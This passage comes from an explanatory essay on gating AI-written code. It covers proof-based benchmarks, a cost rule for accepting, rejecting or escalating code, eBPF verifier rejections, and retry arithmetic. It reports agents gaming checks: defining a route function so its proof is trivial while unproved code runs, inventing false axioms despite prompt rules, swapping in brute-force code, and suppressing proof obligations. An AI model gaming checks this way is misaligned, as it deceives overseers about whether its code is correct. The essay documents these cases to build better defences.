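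In both tests, every configuration failed on the same ten repositories. The failures also followed a pattern. In one of the ten, a smart contract for a piggy bank, all eight runs proved the same 17 of 23 specifications. Each of those 17 describes a single call, for example that inserting a negative amount fails. The other six describe every state the contract can reach through any sequence of calls, for example that its recorded balance always matches the balance on the blockchain. To prove such a rule, the agent has to find an invariant that every call preserves, which is like finding a loop invariant for the whole system.

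Many security rules are statements about all reachable states, such as "No sequence of requests lets one user read another's files." Testing requests one at a time won't establish that such a rule holds.

Specifications were also harder to prove when they needed many layers of helper theorems. Ye and colleagues counted the layers each specification needed in the proofs from one successful run. In other runs of the main test, agents proved 83.9% of the specifications that needed no helper theorems, but only 50.6% of those that needed four or more layers.

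In a repository for checking website certificates, the best run proved 112 of 119 specifications. All eight runs failed on the same seven, four of which concern wildcard names such as `*.example.com`. A checker that mishandles wildcards may trust the wrong website, so those four could matter more at a trust boundary than many of the 112.

### How Vero's grader deals with shortcuts

The grader first copies the agent's work from marked regions into a clean copy of the repository. This discards any changes made elsewhere, so an agent can't weaken a specification or delete a theorem it failed to prove.

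Next, the grader lists the axioms behind each proof and accepts only Lean's three standard ones, plus any that the benchmark's makers have approved. This check rejected 368 results. Most used a command that settles a claim by running compiled code, bypassing Lean's small proof-checking kernel. Such claims could well be true, but the grader rejects the proofs because accepting them would mean trusting the compiler as well as the kernel. GPT-5.5 failed this check on 28 of 53 specifications in one repository, at least partly because it used the command to prove a true statement about a 58-character alphabet.

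Finally, the grader looks for definitions that make a proof trivial. For example, an agent could redefine "less than or equal to" for decimal numbers so that it always holds, which would make any list of them count as sorted. Fixed rules flag suspicious definitions, and a language model judges the doubtful ones.

The most instructive trick appeared in a repository for finding cheapest routes. Lean lets a programmer define a function as "the cost of the cheapest route, if there is one" without giving a method for computing it. Proving that this function returns the cheapest cost is then trivial. The agent defined the function this way but had the compiled program run an ordinary route-finding algorithm, about which it proved nothing. That algorithm agreed with the reference code on all 20,440 graphs that Ye and colleagues generated.

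A gate that required both a proof and a differential test would have accepted this submission, although the proof didn't apply to the code that runs. A stronger specification wouldn't have helped, because the agent could have defined the function to satisfy that one too. The grader now gives no credit to any submission that uses this kind of attachment in its implementation.

### Proving that a specification is impossible

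Sometimes the agent fails because the specification is wrong. Suppose the echo server had to satisfy two rules:

1. Refuse every message shorter than three bytes.
2. Answer the message 00 00 with an empty payload.

The message 00 00 is two bytes long, so no program can satisfy both rules. An agent could keep trying forever, cheat, or report that the specification is wrong. Such a report is weak evidence on its own, because an agent that can't find a proof has a strong incentive to blame the specification.

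Vero has an audit route for this situation, which accepts a complaint only with a machine-checked proof. The route works because each specification is a statement *S*(*p*) about an arbitrary program *p*, so an agent can prove things about all possible programs. Ye and colleagues accept three kinds of proof:

- The supplied reference code violates at least one specification.
- No program *p* satisfies *S*(*p*), for some specification *S*.
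- Each specification in a group is satisfiable alone, but no program satisfies the whole group.

The echo server's two rules are an example of the third kind, and Vero's certificate repository contained a real one. One specification required a decoder to recognise the character "=" as padding. Another required it to reject every character between "9" and "A" in the standard character table, which includes "=". Human reviewers had missed this conflict. GPT-5.5 proved it with a one-line contradiction, and the repair was to exclude "=" from the second rule.

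While building the benchmark, Ye and colleagues ran the audit with two agents and found 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 repositories. Sixteen came from translation errors in a single repository, so they weren't independent discoveries. One agent found 33 of the faulty specifications and the other found 30, with 25 in common. The team repaired all 38 before measuring the agents' performance.

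A person still has to decide on the repair. In one repository, four specifications about counting bits failed for very long inputs because the count no longer fit in 64 bits. The second agent rejected the first proposed repair, which was also wrong.

A deployment gate could use the same route to escalate. The reviewer would receive a proved contradiction and know which rules to look at, without reading the agent's failed attempts. Sun, Fong and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Approach to Verified Production Cryptographic Libraries*, give their agent a similar way to stop. The attempt ends if a machine confirms a counterexample, but if the agent merely reports that a contract is false, the system schedules another attempt with a larger budget.

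The audit route can't detect a specification that some program satisfies but nobody wanted, such as the echo server's contract, which covers only well-formed messages.

### What neither study measures

Philipp's agents finished everything, while Vero's best agent finished 27 of 43 repositories. These results are compatible because the agents worked under different conditions. Philipp's agents had a human supervisor and could stop once they had guaranteed the absence of run-time errors. Vero's worked alone, with a 90-minute limit, against specifications they couldn't change. Philipp's study is good evidence that agents can produce large amounts of boundary code with modest guarantees. Vero is better evidence of how often they reach strong guarantees, at least for code that translates neatly into Lean.

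Neither study had the same agents write the same software without a prover, so we can't tell how many defects the proofs prevented. The studies also didn't measure how many defects remain in code that passed every check, which is needed to estimate a gate's false-accept rate. Both studies concern new code. Ye and colleagues leave later changes to verified software for future work, although most of what reaches a real gate is a change to existing code.

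Vero doesn't measure speed either, and agents took advantage of that. One repository solves the assignment problem, for example by matching workers to jobs at the lowest total cost. The reference code uses a fast but intricate algorithm. In the main test, agents in three configurations replaced it with code that tries every possible matching. This made the proofs much easier, but with 20 workers and 20 jobs the code has to try about 2.4 × 10^18 matchings.

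Ye and colleagues point out that the replacement is correct but unusable in production. At a trust boundary it would also be a vulnerability, because an attacker could keep the server busy indefinitely by sending one moderately large problem. A gate therefore needs a time limit or a speed test as well as the proof.

### Larger projects since the summer of 2026

Vero's scores are probably out of date, because the models it tested now have successors. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) describes several established formal-reasoning benchmarks as close to saturation. But some high scores depend on generous conditions. *SeVerus* (2026) notes that the best agent in an earlier study solved more than 80% of 849 proof tasks from real Rust projects, but that the benchmark didn't fully test agents on projects where nobody had yet written the helper proofs.

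Sun and colleagues ran Claude Fable 5 on Curve25519-dalek, a cryptographic library that the messaging app Signal uses. The agent received the contracts for the library's public functions and a set of trusted mathematical facts, and wrote all the internal specifications and proofs in 11.4 hours for $467. The library's original developers needed three people and five months for their own proof. This comparison somewhat overstates the agent's advantage, because it started with the contracts and trusted facts already written.

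An earlier version of the system had reported success on 97.1% of the library. Sun and colleagues audited the result and found that 11 proofs rested on axioms the agent had invented, all but one of them false for some inputs. Five more proofs broke other parts of the library. The prompt had forbidden both, but nothing enforced those rules. The only rule a program enforced, against changing the specification, held through all 451 rounds. The same model later proved corrected versions of all 11 properties for $45, so the agent had invented axioms for problems it could solve.

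Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used Claude Code agents to verify xv6, a small operating system kernel of 6,657 lines. The work took 102 days, produced 1.6 million lines of proof and exposed 11 bugs. The proof covers code running on several processor cores at once, which Vero does not cover. The agents needed a lot of human direction, with prompts about three times as long as the paper. The proof doesn't yet rule out one process leaking data to another, which is a serious gap if the kernel must keep untrusted programs apart.

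In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced a proof about the code behind Signal's encryption. According to ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026), human experts reviewed every specification, and the whole process took four weeks. As a check, the researchers put two old bugs back into an isolated copy of the code, and the system proved both versions insecure. Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* explains that the proof applies to the compiled program, so it does not depend on the compiler being correct. But Libnanews' *Signal* notes that people must still trust about 26,000 lines of specification and machine description, and that the proof assumes the low-level cryptographic routines are correct.

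In these three projects, people wrote the code and agents wrote the proofs. *Stop Handcrafting Your Engine! GenDB-V* (2026) describes a system closer to a gate for AI-written code, in which agents write both a database engine and its Verus proofs. The system checks each submission in an isolated environment against a specification that the agents can't change. Verus then verifies and compiles the code in a single run, so an agent can't have one program verified and a different one deployed.

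## When should a gate accept, reject or ask a human?

A gate often has to accept, reject or escalate code on incomplete evidence, and any of these choices can turn out badly. For example, the tests may pass but cover only some inputs, or the prover may discharge 40 obligations and time out on two more.

If a gate accepts defective code at a trust boundary, attackers can exploit the defect until somebody notices. If it rejects correct code, a feature or a security fix arrives late and somebody reworks code that was fine. Escalating takes a reviewer's time, and the reviewer may still miss a defect.

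### Chow's rule

Engineers faced a similar choice in the 1950s, when they built machines to read printed characters. A smudged character might be a 3 or an 8, and the machine could guess or refuse to answer. Chow (1957) weighted errors, refusals and correct readings to look for the best possible system. Chow's follow-up, *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), describes the best rule for refusing and shows how the error rate falls as the machine refuses more often.

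The machine estimates how likely its best answer is to be wrong, and refuses if that chance is too high. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) relates the cut-off to the cost of refusing (*w_r*), of a correct answer (*w_c*) and of a wrong answer (*w_e*):

(*w_r* − *w_c*) / (*w_e* − *w_c*)

If a correct answer has no penalty, a refusal has a penalty of 1 and an error has a penalty of 5, the machine should refuse whenever the chance of error is above 20%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains that this produces three zones for a yes-or-no question. The machine answers "yes" if the probability of "yes" is above 80%, answers "no" if it is below 20%, and refuses in between. It only has to determine which zone the probability falls in, not its exact value.

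(This literature calls a refusal to answer a "rejection". In a deployment gate, the equivalent is escalation.)

Chow's rule gives every refusal the same penalty, whoever handles the refused cases. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) criticises this approach for ignoring the experts who make the final decision, and credits Madras and colleagues with introducing an alternative, learning to defer, in 2018. In learning to defer, the decision to hand over a case also depends on how well the expert is likely to do. A deployment gate needs to take this into account too, because a reviewer who misses half of all defects is much less useful than one who misses none.

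### A cost rule for the gate

The rule needs five quantities:

- *q* is the chance that code which passed the checks is defective.
- *L* is the loss from a defect in service.
- *R* is the cost of a review.
- *m* is the share of defects that the reviewer misses.
- *K* is the cost of rejecting the code, in delay and rework.

The expected cost of each outcome is then:

```
accept      q × L
escalate    R + q × m × L
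reject      K
```

The line for escalation assumes that the reviewer never rejects correct code. It also leaves out the cost of redoing defective code that the reviewer catches.

Accepting is cheaper than escalating if *qL* is less than *R* + *qmL*. Subtracting *qmL* from both sides and dividing by *L*(1 − *m*) gives

accept if *q* < *R* / (*L*(1 − *m*))

Rejecting is cheaper than escalating if *K* is less than *R* + *qmL*, which gives

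reject if *q* > (*K* − *R*) / (*mL*)

Between the two thresholds, the gate should escalate. But there may be nothing between them. The lower threshold is below the upper one only if

1 − *m* > *R* / *K*

The left side is the share of defects that the reviewer catches, and the right side is the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of a rejection. If a review costs a fifteenth as much as a rejection, a reviewer who catches fewer than one defect in fifteen isn't worth asking, however large the possible loss. Without a useful reviewer, the gate should accept if *q* is below *K*/*L* and reject otherwise.

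Suppose 20% of an agent's submissions are defective, and the checks pass 10% of defective submissions and 95% of correct ones. Out of 1,000 submissions, 200 are defective, and 20 of those pass. The other 800 are correct, and 760 of those pass. So *q*, the share of passing submissions that are defective, is 20/780, or about 2.6%.

Let *L* be 100,000, *R* 200, *K* 3,000 and *m* 0.5. The lower threshold is then 200/50,000, or 0.4%, and the upper one is 2,800/50,000, or 5.6%. Code with a *q* of about 2.6% falls between them, so it goes to a human. On average, accepting it would cost 2,564, escalating it 1,482 and rejecting it 3,000.

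If *L* is only 5,000, the lower threshold rises to 8% and the gate accepts the same code, at an expected cost of 128. A team could run the same checks on code that checks permissions and code that draws a chart, get the same results, and still be right to send only the permissions code to a reviewer.

Leaving out the cost of redoing caught code makes little difference when *L* is 100,000. If each defect the reviewer catches also costs *K*, the escalation band runs from 0.41% to 5.4%. The omission matters more when *L* is close to *K*. When *L* is 5,000, including the cost raises the lower threshold from 8% to 20%.

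(With that cost included, the rule turns into Chow's if the reviewer never misses a defect and *L* is twice *K*. The thresholds are then *R*/*K* and 1 − *R*/*K*.)

### How much depends on *q*

The example assumed that 10% of defective code passes. If only 1% passes, *q* falls to 0.26% and the gate accepts. If 25% passes, *q* rises to 6.2% and the gate rejects. So the same agent, reviewer and costs can lead to any of the three outcomes, depending on the share of defective code that passes, which teams rarely know. Neither Philipp's study nor Vero measured this share for proofs.

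For weaker checks, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026), in *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, report enough to work it out. Their reviewers examined 1,080 code samples written by OpenAI's GPT-4o and judged 39% vulnerable. Two widely used static analysers, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it, did badly on the same samples. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable samples and labelled 80% of all samples secure. Semgrep found 54% and labelled 60% secure. The chance that a sample is vulnerable although the tool labelled it secure is then

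CodeQL: 0.39 × 0.66 / 0.80 ≈ 32%

Semgrep: 0.39 × 0.46 / 0.60 ≈ 30%

A pass from either tool lowers the chance of a vulnerability only from 39% to about 30%. With an *L* of 100,000, the gate should still reject code that passes, even when a reviewer is available. Since about 70% of this code is fine, the remedy is to run a stronger check rather than rewrite the code. These rates are probably too high for ordinary code from a current model, because GPT-4o is old and each task targeted a known weakness. However, the reviewers checked each sample only for that weakness, so they may have missed others.

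Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are exact. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when they contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of data, which worked better on remote-sensing images. A gate could similarly have separate thresholds for parsers, permission checks and key handling, which already differ in both *q* and *L*.

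### When there aren't enough reviewers

If the agents submit 50 changes a day and the reviewers can handle 10, the gate can escalate at most 20% of changes. In the example with an *L* of 100,000, 78% of submissions pass the checks, so 39 changes a day fall in the escalation band and the reviewers can't get to 29 of them. Accepting those 29 is slightly cheaper than rejecting them, but each costs about 1,080 more than it would with a review. The shortage costs about 31,000 a day, which is a strong argument for hiring a reviewer or improving the checks.

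If the changes differ in risk, the reviewers should get those where a review saves the most. A review saves the most where accepting and rejecting cost the same, at *q* = *K*/*L*. In the example this is 3%, where a review saves 1,300, compared with nothing at 0.4% or 5.6%. The riskiest changes benefit less from review because the gate can simply reject them. When reviewers are short of time, the gate should therefore narrow the band it sends to review from both ends towards 3%.

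A monthly average can hide days when reviewers receive more changes than they can handle. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) limits the number of cases per expert in each batch, such as a working day, because a workload balanced over a month may still be uneven from day to day. If agents submit 150 changes on Monday and none on Tuesday or Wednesday, 10 reviews cover less than 7% of Monday's changes.

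The changes left over from Monday could wait, but they would delay everything behind them. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) counts this delay against asking an expert. A language model answers a stream of questions, and the system either outputs each answer or adds the question to an expert's queue. It compares the expected loss from a wrong answer with the cost of the review plus the extra waiting it would cause. A question that would go to the expert when the queue is short may therefore not go when the queue is long. On a set of medical exam questions, taking the queue into account made no difference when experts kept up with the arrivals, but it greatly reduced costs when they didn't.

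Their system can't reject anything, so when the queue is full it outputs the model's answer. A deployment gate shouldn't do this, because an attacker who controlled some of the submissions could fill the queue with harmless changes and then send a harmful one. When the queue is full at a trust boundary, the gate should hold the code or return it.

Saketos and colleagues also point out that the system only learns from the cases it defers. If it accepts an answer, nobody finds out whether the answer was right. A gate that starts with too low an estimate of *q* for some kind of change will accept every such change and never collect the evidence that would correct the estimate. (Incidents would eventually correct it, but avoiding those is the purpose of the gate.)

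Their algorithm therefore starts from a pessimistic estimate and relaxes it slowly as reviews come in. In a run of 50,000 questions, 100 reviews without an error justify an assumed accuracy of only 88%. By this standard, it would take about 3,300 reviews without an error to show that *q* is below 0.4%, or 330 working days at 10 reviews a day. At the ordinary 95% confidence level, it would take about 750, or about twice that if reviewers miss half of the defects. A team that wants the estimate to stay current could also send reviewers a small random sample of accepted changes.

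Meta runs a gate of this general kind at large scale. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR, which accepts low-risk changes and passes the rest to a human. Meta built it because changes per developer had risen by 51% in a year, mostly due to AI agents, while the share reviewed within 24 hours was falling.

RADAR first excludes certain areas, such as open-source code. A trained model then scores each change by its risk of causing an incident in production. For example, the riskiest 10% of changes might include 60% of those that cause incidents. A change in that group would then be more than 13 times as likely to cause an incident as a change outside it. A language model also reviews the code and must rate its confidence that the change is safe at 8 out of 10 or higher. AI agents make many of these changes from standard prompts, and a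 prompt qualifies only if its changes have caused no incidents in the past 60 days. Each prompt also has a daily limit, which ranges from 10 to 2,000 changes.

By the time of the study, RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Meta had also relaxed the risk threshold so that the safest 50% of changes qualified, up from 25%. The changes that RADAR reviewed caused incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes, and developers reverted them a third as often.

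RADAR deliberately picks the safest changes, so these ratios don't show that automated review is as good as human review. A footnote is more informative, though its wording is unclear. Experts examined the incidents, and "none were deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer". This probably means a reviewer wouldn't have caught them either. If so, *m* is close to 1 for such defects, and escalating them would have achieved little.

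### From evidence to outcome

A gate doesn't observe *q* directly. It gets a test result, a proof or an error message, and has to work out what to do with it:

| Evidence | What it means for *q* | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample that makes the code fail when run | A defect is almost certain, unless the specification is wrong | Reject, and attach the input |
| Timeout or crash of the checker | *q* stays about where the other evidence put it | Retry with more time, then apply the cost rule |
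| Unproved obligation | Often an incomplete proof, sometimes a defect | Test the same statement, then apply the cost rule |
| Changed specification | Results against the new specification don't count yet | Escalate to the specification's owner |
| Code outside the specification's coverage | No reliable estimate | Escalate, or reject if nobody can review it |

A prover timeout shouldn't automatically send code to a human. Suppose the prover times out equally often on correct and defective code. If the gate has run no other check, the chance of a defect is still 20%. With an *L* of 100,000, escalating would cost 200 + 0.2 × 0.5 × 100,000, or 10,200, so the gate should reject. If the code has already passed the tests in the example, *q* is 2.6% and the gate should escalate. Tests are therefore worth running even when the gate mainly relies on proof.

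An unproved obligation can be more useful to a reviewer than a timeout on the whole program, because the reviewer knows which statement is in doubt and can concentrate on it. If this lowered *m* from 0.5 to 0.1, escalation would cost 2,200 even at a *q* of 20%, which is less than rejection.

A changed specification should go to a human even if the code passes every check. An agent that can't prove the echo server's strict contract could narrow the contract to cover only well-formed messages, and the tolerant server would then pass. Reading the change to the contract takes a minute or two, so *R* is small as well.

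In research on classifiers, *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguity, where a model can't determine which answer is right, from novelty, where a case is too different from the training data. An unproved obligation is usually ambiguity, while code outside the specification's coverage is novelty. For example, a defect rate measured on parsers doesn't apply to a new authentication module that no contract mentions.

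Most changes produce several results, so the gate also has to combine them. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) describes a release gate for systems that answer questions from a collection of documents, and its method would work for code too. A single blocking result stops the release, and missing evidence leads to a manual review instead of a release. Averaging would be dangerous because 99 passes could outweigh a counterexample.

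The gate should also report its findings to the reviewer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 64.9% of respondents put off reviewing AI-written pull requests with vague or generic descriptions, and 51.0% put off those that changed the code's behaviour but lacked tests. An escalated change is more likely to get a prompt review if it comes with the unproved obligation, the test results and the relevant lines of the specification.

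### Is "unknown" a failure?

Two policies are common for inconclusive results. One is to treat them as failures until a person has checked them. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) proposes this for critical code. AIRA is a list of 15 checks for code that hides its own failures, for example by reporting success after failing to save a record. Each check yields PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN. On critical paths, UNKNOWN counts as a conditional FAIL, which a reviewer can lift after checking by hand.

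The other policy is to have a human always decide when to end the process, whatever the tools report. Firouzi and Ghafari propose a system in which an AI writes code, tools and language models examine it, and experts send it back with comments until they are satisfied. The tools calculate a score to help the experts set priorities, but only the experts can end the process, and at least two must review each result. They haven't tested the system.

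Under the cost rule, a second reviewer can be well worthwhile. If two reviewers miss defects independently, *m* falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while *R* doubles to 400. At a *q* of 2.6% and an *L* of 100,000, the expected cost drops from 1,482 to 1,041. A second reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the first would add much less. But if every change needs two reviews, 50 changes a day need 100 reviews. A team that can do only 10 reviews a day would release five changes, including trivial ones, and would probably start to skim.

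AIRA's policy saves reviewers' attention only if tools settle most cases. Two of its 15 checks require human judgment, so the policy, taken literally, sends every change on a critical path to a person. On those paths, it differs little from Firouzi and Ghafari's policy. With an executable specification, a gate can settle many changes completely by proof, which makes conditional failure the better policy for a trust boundary. It keeps unsettled code out of service by default and frees reviewers for the cases where they can change the outcome.

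Many reviewers already say they would block AI-written code that they can't fully verify. In *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) asked 239 practitioners in 31 countries what they do when they can't verify part of a change in time. For AI-written changes, 43.9% said they would block approval, compared with 19.4% for human-written changes. They may be less strict in practice.

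### The eBPF verifier: a gate with nobody to ask

The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier can only accept or reject a program, because programs load automatically, often while a machine is starting up, with no reviewer available. A defect could crash the kernel, which makes *L* very large, so the verifier rejects any program it can't show to be safe.

*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) gives an example of a false reject. A program writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. If the first is *n* bytes long, the second starts at byte *n* and can be at most 800 − *n* bytes long, so it always ends by byte 800. But the verifier tracks the start and the length as separate ranges, each from 0 to 800. It therefore calculates that the second record could reach byte 1,600, and the kernel rejects the program.

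False rejects can cause worse harm than a day of rework. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* (Vishwanathan, Narayana and Nagarakatte, 2026) cites an outage involving Cilium, software that manages network connections between applications in a data centre. After a machine restarted, the kernel rejected valid Cilium programs and an entire cluster lost connectivity. *K* was far larger then than it would have been in a test before deployment. A team can reduce such harm by running the gate early, on the kernel version it uses in service.

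One cause of such rejections is that the verifier misses contradictions in its own records and so follows impossible branches, like the one for −136. Suppose its range for a value is 0 to 15, but its record of the individual bits shows that the value is exactly 15. An older version of the verifier checked only the range, so it entered a branch for values up to 10 and narrowed the range to 0 to 10, which contradicts the bits. When it later detected a problem, it reset the range to "any value" and continued, with so little information left that harmless code could look unsafe. Exploring impossible branches also counts toward the limit on how many instructions the verifier may examine, and the kernel rejects programs that exceed this limit, in effect treating a timeout as a failure.

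Vishwanathan and colleagues fix this with a quick test for contradictions. If the range is 5 to 11 and the bits allow only 4 and 12, the test jumps from 5 to the next value the bits allow, which is 12. Since 12 is outside the range, no value fits both descriptions, and the verifier can skip the branch. The test adds about 1.5% to the verifier's running time on average, and its central operation is already part of Linux.

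Two studies of the eBPF verifier found false rejects, but neither gives the rate for all programs, since most rejections never reach a public forum. Zheng, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections*, reproduced 235 rejections from sources such as online questions and bug reports. In 191 of them (81%), the program had a bug. In the other 44, the source code was correct, and the rejection was caused by the compiler in 18 cases, the environment in 14 and the verifier in 12. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex*, examined 72 changes that developers had made to satisfy the verifier and found that the original program was safe every time. They looked specifically for such workarounds, so their result doesn't conflict with the first study's.

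The workarounds also have drawbacks. In 27 of the 72 cases, developers split up or simplified a program that exceeded the verifier's limits. The developers of BMC, a cache that runs inside the kernel, had to split what should have been two programs into seven. Others wrote short pieces in assembly language so that the compiler wouldn't optimise the code into a form that the verifier rejects. Changes like these make code harder to read and maintain, so a strict gate may make some later defects more likely.

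Rejected code is easier to repair when the gate explains the rejection clearly. Zheng and colleagues found that 47% of the rejections they reproduced returned only a general "invalid argument" code, and that one error message covered nine different causes. They built a tool that finds the point where the verifier lost the information it needed. The language model Qwen3.6 27B repaired 22 of 75 faulty programs at the first attempt when given the verifier's raw log, and 38 when given the tool's explanation.

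Making a gate less strict to reduce false rejects can cause false accepts. Sun proposed adding a proof checker to the kernel for this purpose, but Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in it. The checker skipped some steps and used some incorrect rules for rewriting formulas. They showed that an attacker could forge a proof and get an unsafe program accepted. Their replacement, Keel, has a machine-checked proof that it accepts only valid proofs. It rejected the forged proofs and, in a collection of 1,891 proofs, accepted 16 valid ones that the original checker had rejected.

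## What changes when rejected code goes back to the AI for another attempt?

When a gate rejects code, it usually returns an error to the agent, which changes the code and resubmits it until the gate accepts a version or someone stops the process. Human programmers do much the same with a failing test, but an agent can make twenty attempts in a morning with nobody watching.

The tolerant echo server answers 00 02 "hello" with "he" when it should refuse the message. The gate could return only the word "rejected", or it could return the message along with the correct response and the server's actual one. The fuller report would point the agent to the leftover bytes and probably to the `>=`, but it would also reveal exactly what the gate tried. If the agent then made the server refuse that one message without changing the comparison, the code would pass the same test next time.

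Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, checked agents' work with hidden tests and let the agents repair what failed. When GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 were told only that verification had failed, they repaired about 30% of their mistakes in the first round and 54–59% within eight rounds. No round after the fourth added more than 3 percentage points. Telling the agents once which tests had failed helped as much as about three rejections without that information. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) found that a test that fails before the repair and passes after it keeps agents from accepting a plausible but wrong patch.

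*What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026) ran each project's full test suite on second attempts that had fixed the reported bug. Plain retries broke other tests in 3 of 54 cases, and retries given only a written lesson from the failure did so in 3 of 67. Retries shown a digest of the failing tests broke other tests in 9 of 64 cases, and those also shown the transcript of the first attempt did so in 16 of 72. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that an agent shown the failing tests focuses on passing them.

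When the gate rejects correct code, the agent tries to repair it anyway and may break it. According to *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026), the repair loop is worth having only if it repairs more than it breaks. Suppose 10% of submissions are defective, the gate catches 80% of those, and the agent repairs half of what the gate catches. The loop then turns 4% of all submissions from wrong to right. If the gate also rejects 10% of correct code and the agent breaks half of it, the loop turns 4.5% of all submissions from right to wrong and does net harm. In practice, the agent seems to break much less than half. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected correct submissions at random, about 98% of the needless repairs left the code working.

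### The arithmetic of retries

Now suppose the agent can't do the task at all, and the gate wrongly passes 5% of bad attempts. The gate stops any one attempt with probability 0.95. If the attempts are independent, it stops all twenty with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of a false accept is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

After five attempts it is already 23%, and after ten it is 40%.

Most tasks are not impossible, so the general case needs two numbers. Let *a* be the chance that an attempt is correct and the gate accepts it, *b* the chance that it is defective and the gate accepts it, and *s* their sum. For attempt number *j* to be a false accept, the gate must have rejected all the earlier attempts, which gives a probability of (1 − *s*)^(*j* − 1) × *b*. Adding this up over all *j*, as *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) does, gives *b*/*s*. With a limit of *N* attempts, the chance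 of a false accept is

(*b*/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*)

The share *b*/*s* doesn't depend on the number of attempts, so for any single task, code accepted on the twentieth attempt is no more likely to be wrong than code accepted on the first. Across a mix of tasks, however, code accepted later is more likely to be wrong, because the tasks still in the loop are the harder ones.

Say a team has 1,000 tasks. On 900 of them, each attempt is correct with probability 90%, and the other 100 are beyond the agent. The gate passes all correct code and 5% of defective code. Sorted by the attempt on which the gate accepted it, the code looks like this:

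| Attempt | Accepted | Of these, defective | Share defective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 820 | 9.5 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 82 | 5.2 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 12 | 4.6 | 38% |
| 4 | 5 | 4.3 | 86% |
| 5 to 20 | 46 | 46 | nearly all |

In total, the gate accepts 69 defective submissions, and 64 of them come from the 100 hard tasks. The share of accepted code that is defective rises from 1.2% with one attempt to 7.2% with twenty, although the agent and the tests haven't changed. In the cost example with a loss of 100,000 per defect, the gate should escalate code with a *q* between 0.4% and 5.6%. So code that passed on the first attempt would go to a reviewer, while code that passed on the second is already bad enough to reject. (Real tasks don't split so neatly into easy and hopeless, so the real figures would rise less steeply.)

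If a proof checker has a faithful specification, retries don't make it more likely to accept defective code. It passes 0% of defective attempts, so the chance that at least one of 20 gets through is 1 − 1^20, or zero. Its mistakes are false rejects, such as timeouts, and another attempt can correct them. Sun and colleagues' agent needed 451 rounds to prove the Curve25519 library, but that number alone is no reason to doubt the result.

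A test suite can't reduce the chance of accepting incorrect code to zero unless it covers every possible input. A proof can't either if the specification is unfaithful, like the echo server's contract, which covers only well-formed messages, or if the agent can suppress proof obligations, as Philipp's agent did.

### Resampling since 2024

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) made this result well known. It studied the simplest loop, in which a model writes one solution after another, without feedback, until one passes the tests. At the time, some people hoped that cheap, weak models could match expensive ones this way.

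The experiment used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, with its original tests as the gate. A much larger set of tests, HumanEval+, then checked whether the accepted solutions were correct. Accepted solutions from weak models were wrong more often than those from strong models, so some models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts. The share of false accepts also grew with the number of attempts because, as the table shows, the models solved the easy problems quickly and later attempts went to the harder ones.

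Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many attempts are worth making if computing is free but a false accept does harm. When a wrong solution did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best number was five or fewer for each of the four models shown. When the harm was large enough, the best number was zero. At a trust boundary, the ratio of harm to benefit is likely to be far above four.

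Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, has since derived an exact formula for the probability of success with several models and tasks of varying difficulty. In one of the paper's examples, Llama-3-8B succeeded in 27% of its attempts at 128 mathematics problems. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

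Iyengar also found that wrong code from stronger models passes a fixed set of tests more often. Across 17 models, the rate ran from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the finding of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted code that is wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong code passes, about 12% of its accepted code is wrong. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong code passes, only about 3% of its accepted code is wrong. The strong model is still the better choice, but on tasks it can't do, its wrong code will pass the same tests after far fewer attempts. All 17 models are old by now, and a team that upgrades its agent would have to measure the rate again.

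More recent studies confirm that tests accept much defective code. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. *Probe to Generate* (2026) added new tests to it and reran the patches of ten leading agents. The new tests rejected 21 to 45 patches per agent that the old ones had accepted. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that stronger tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 previously accepted patches, or about 20%. *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models* (2026) let two small models try again when a public check rejected their code. Final tests then rejected 25 of the 69 solutions the check had accepted from one model, and 11 of 62 from the other.

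### Attempts are not independent

The 64% figure assumes that the attempts are independent. If an agent keeps submitting nearly the same program to the same tests, the gate keeps giving the same verdict, and the chance of a false accept stays near 5%.

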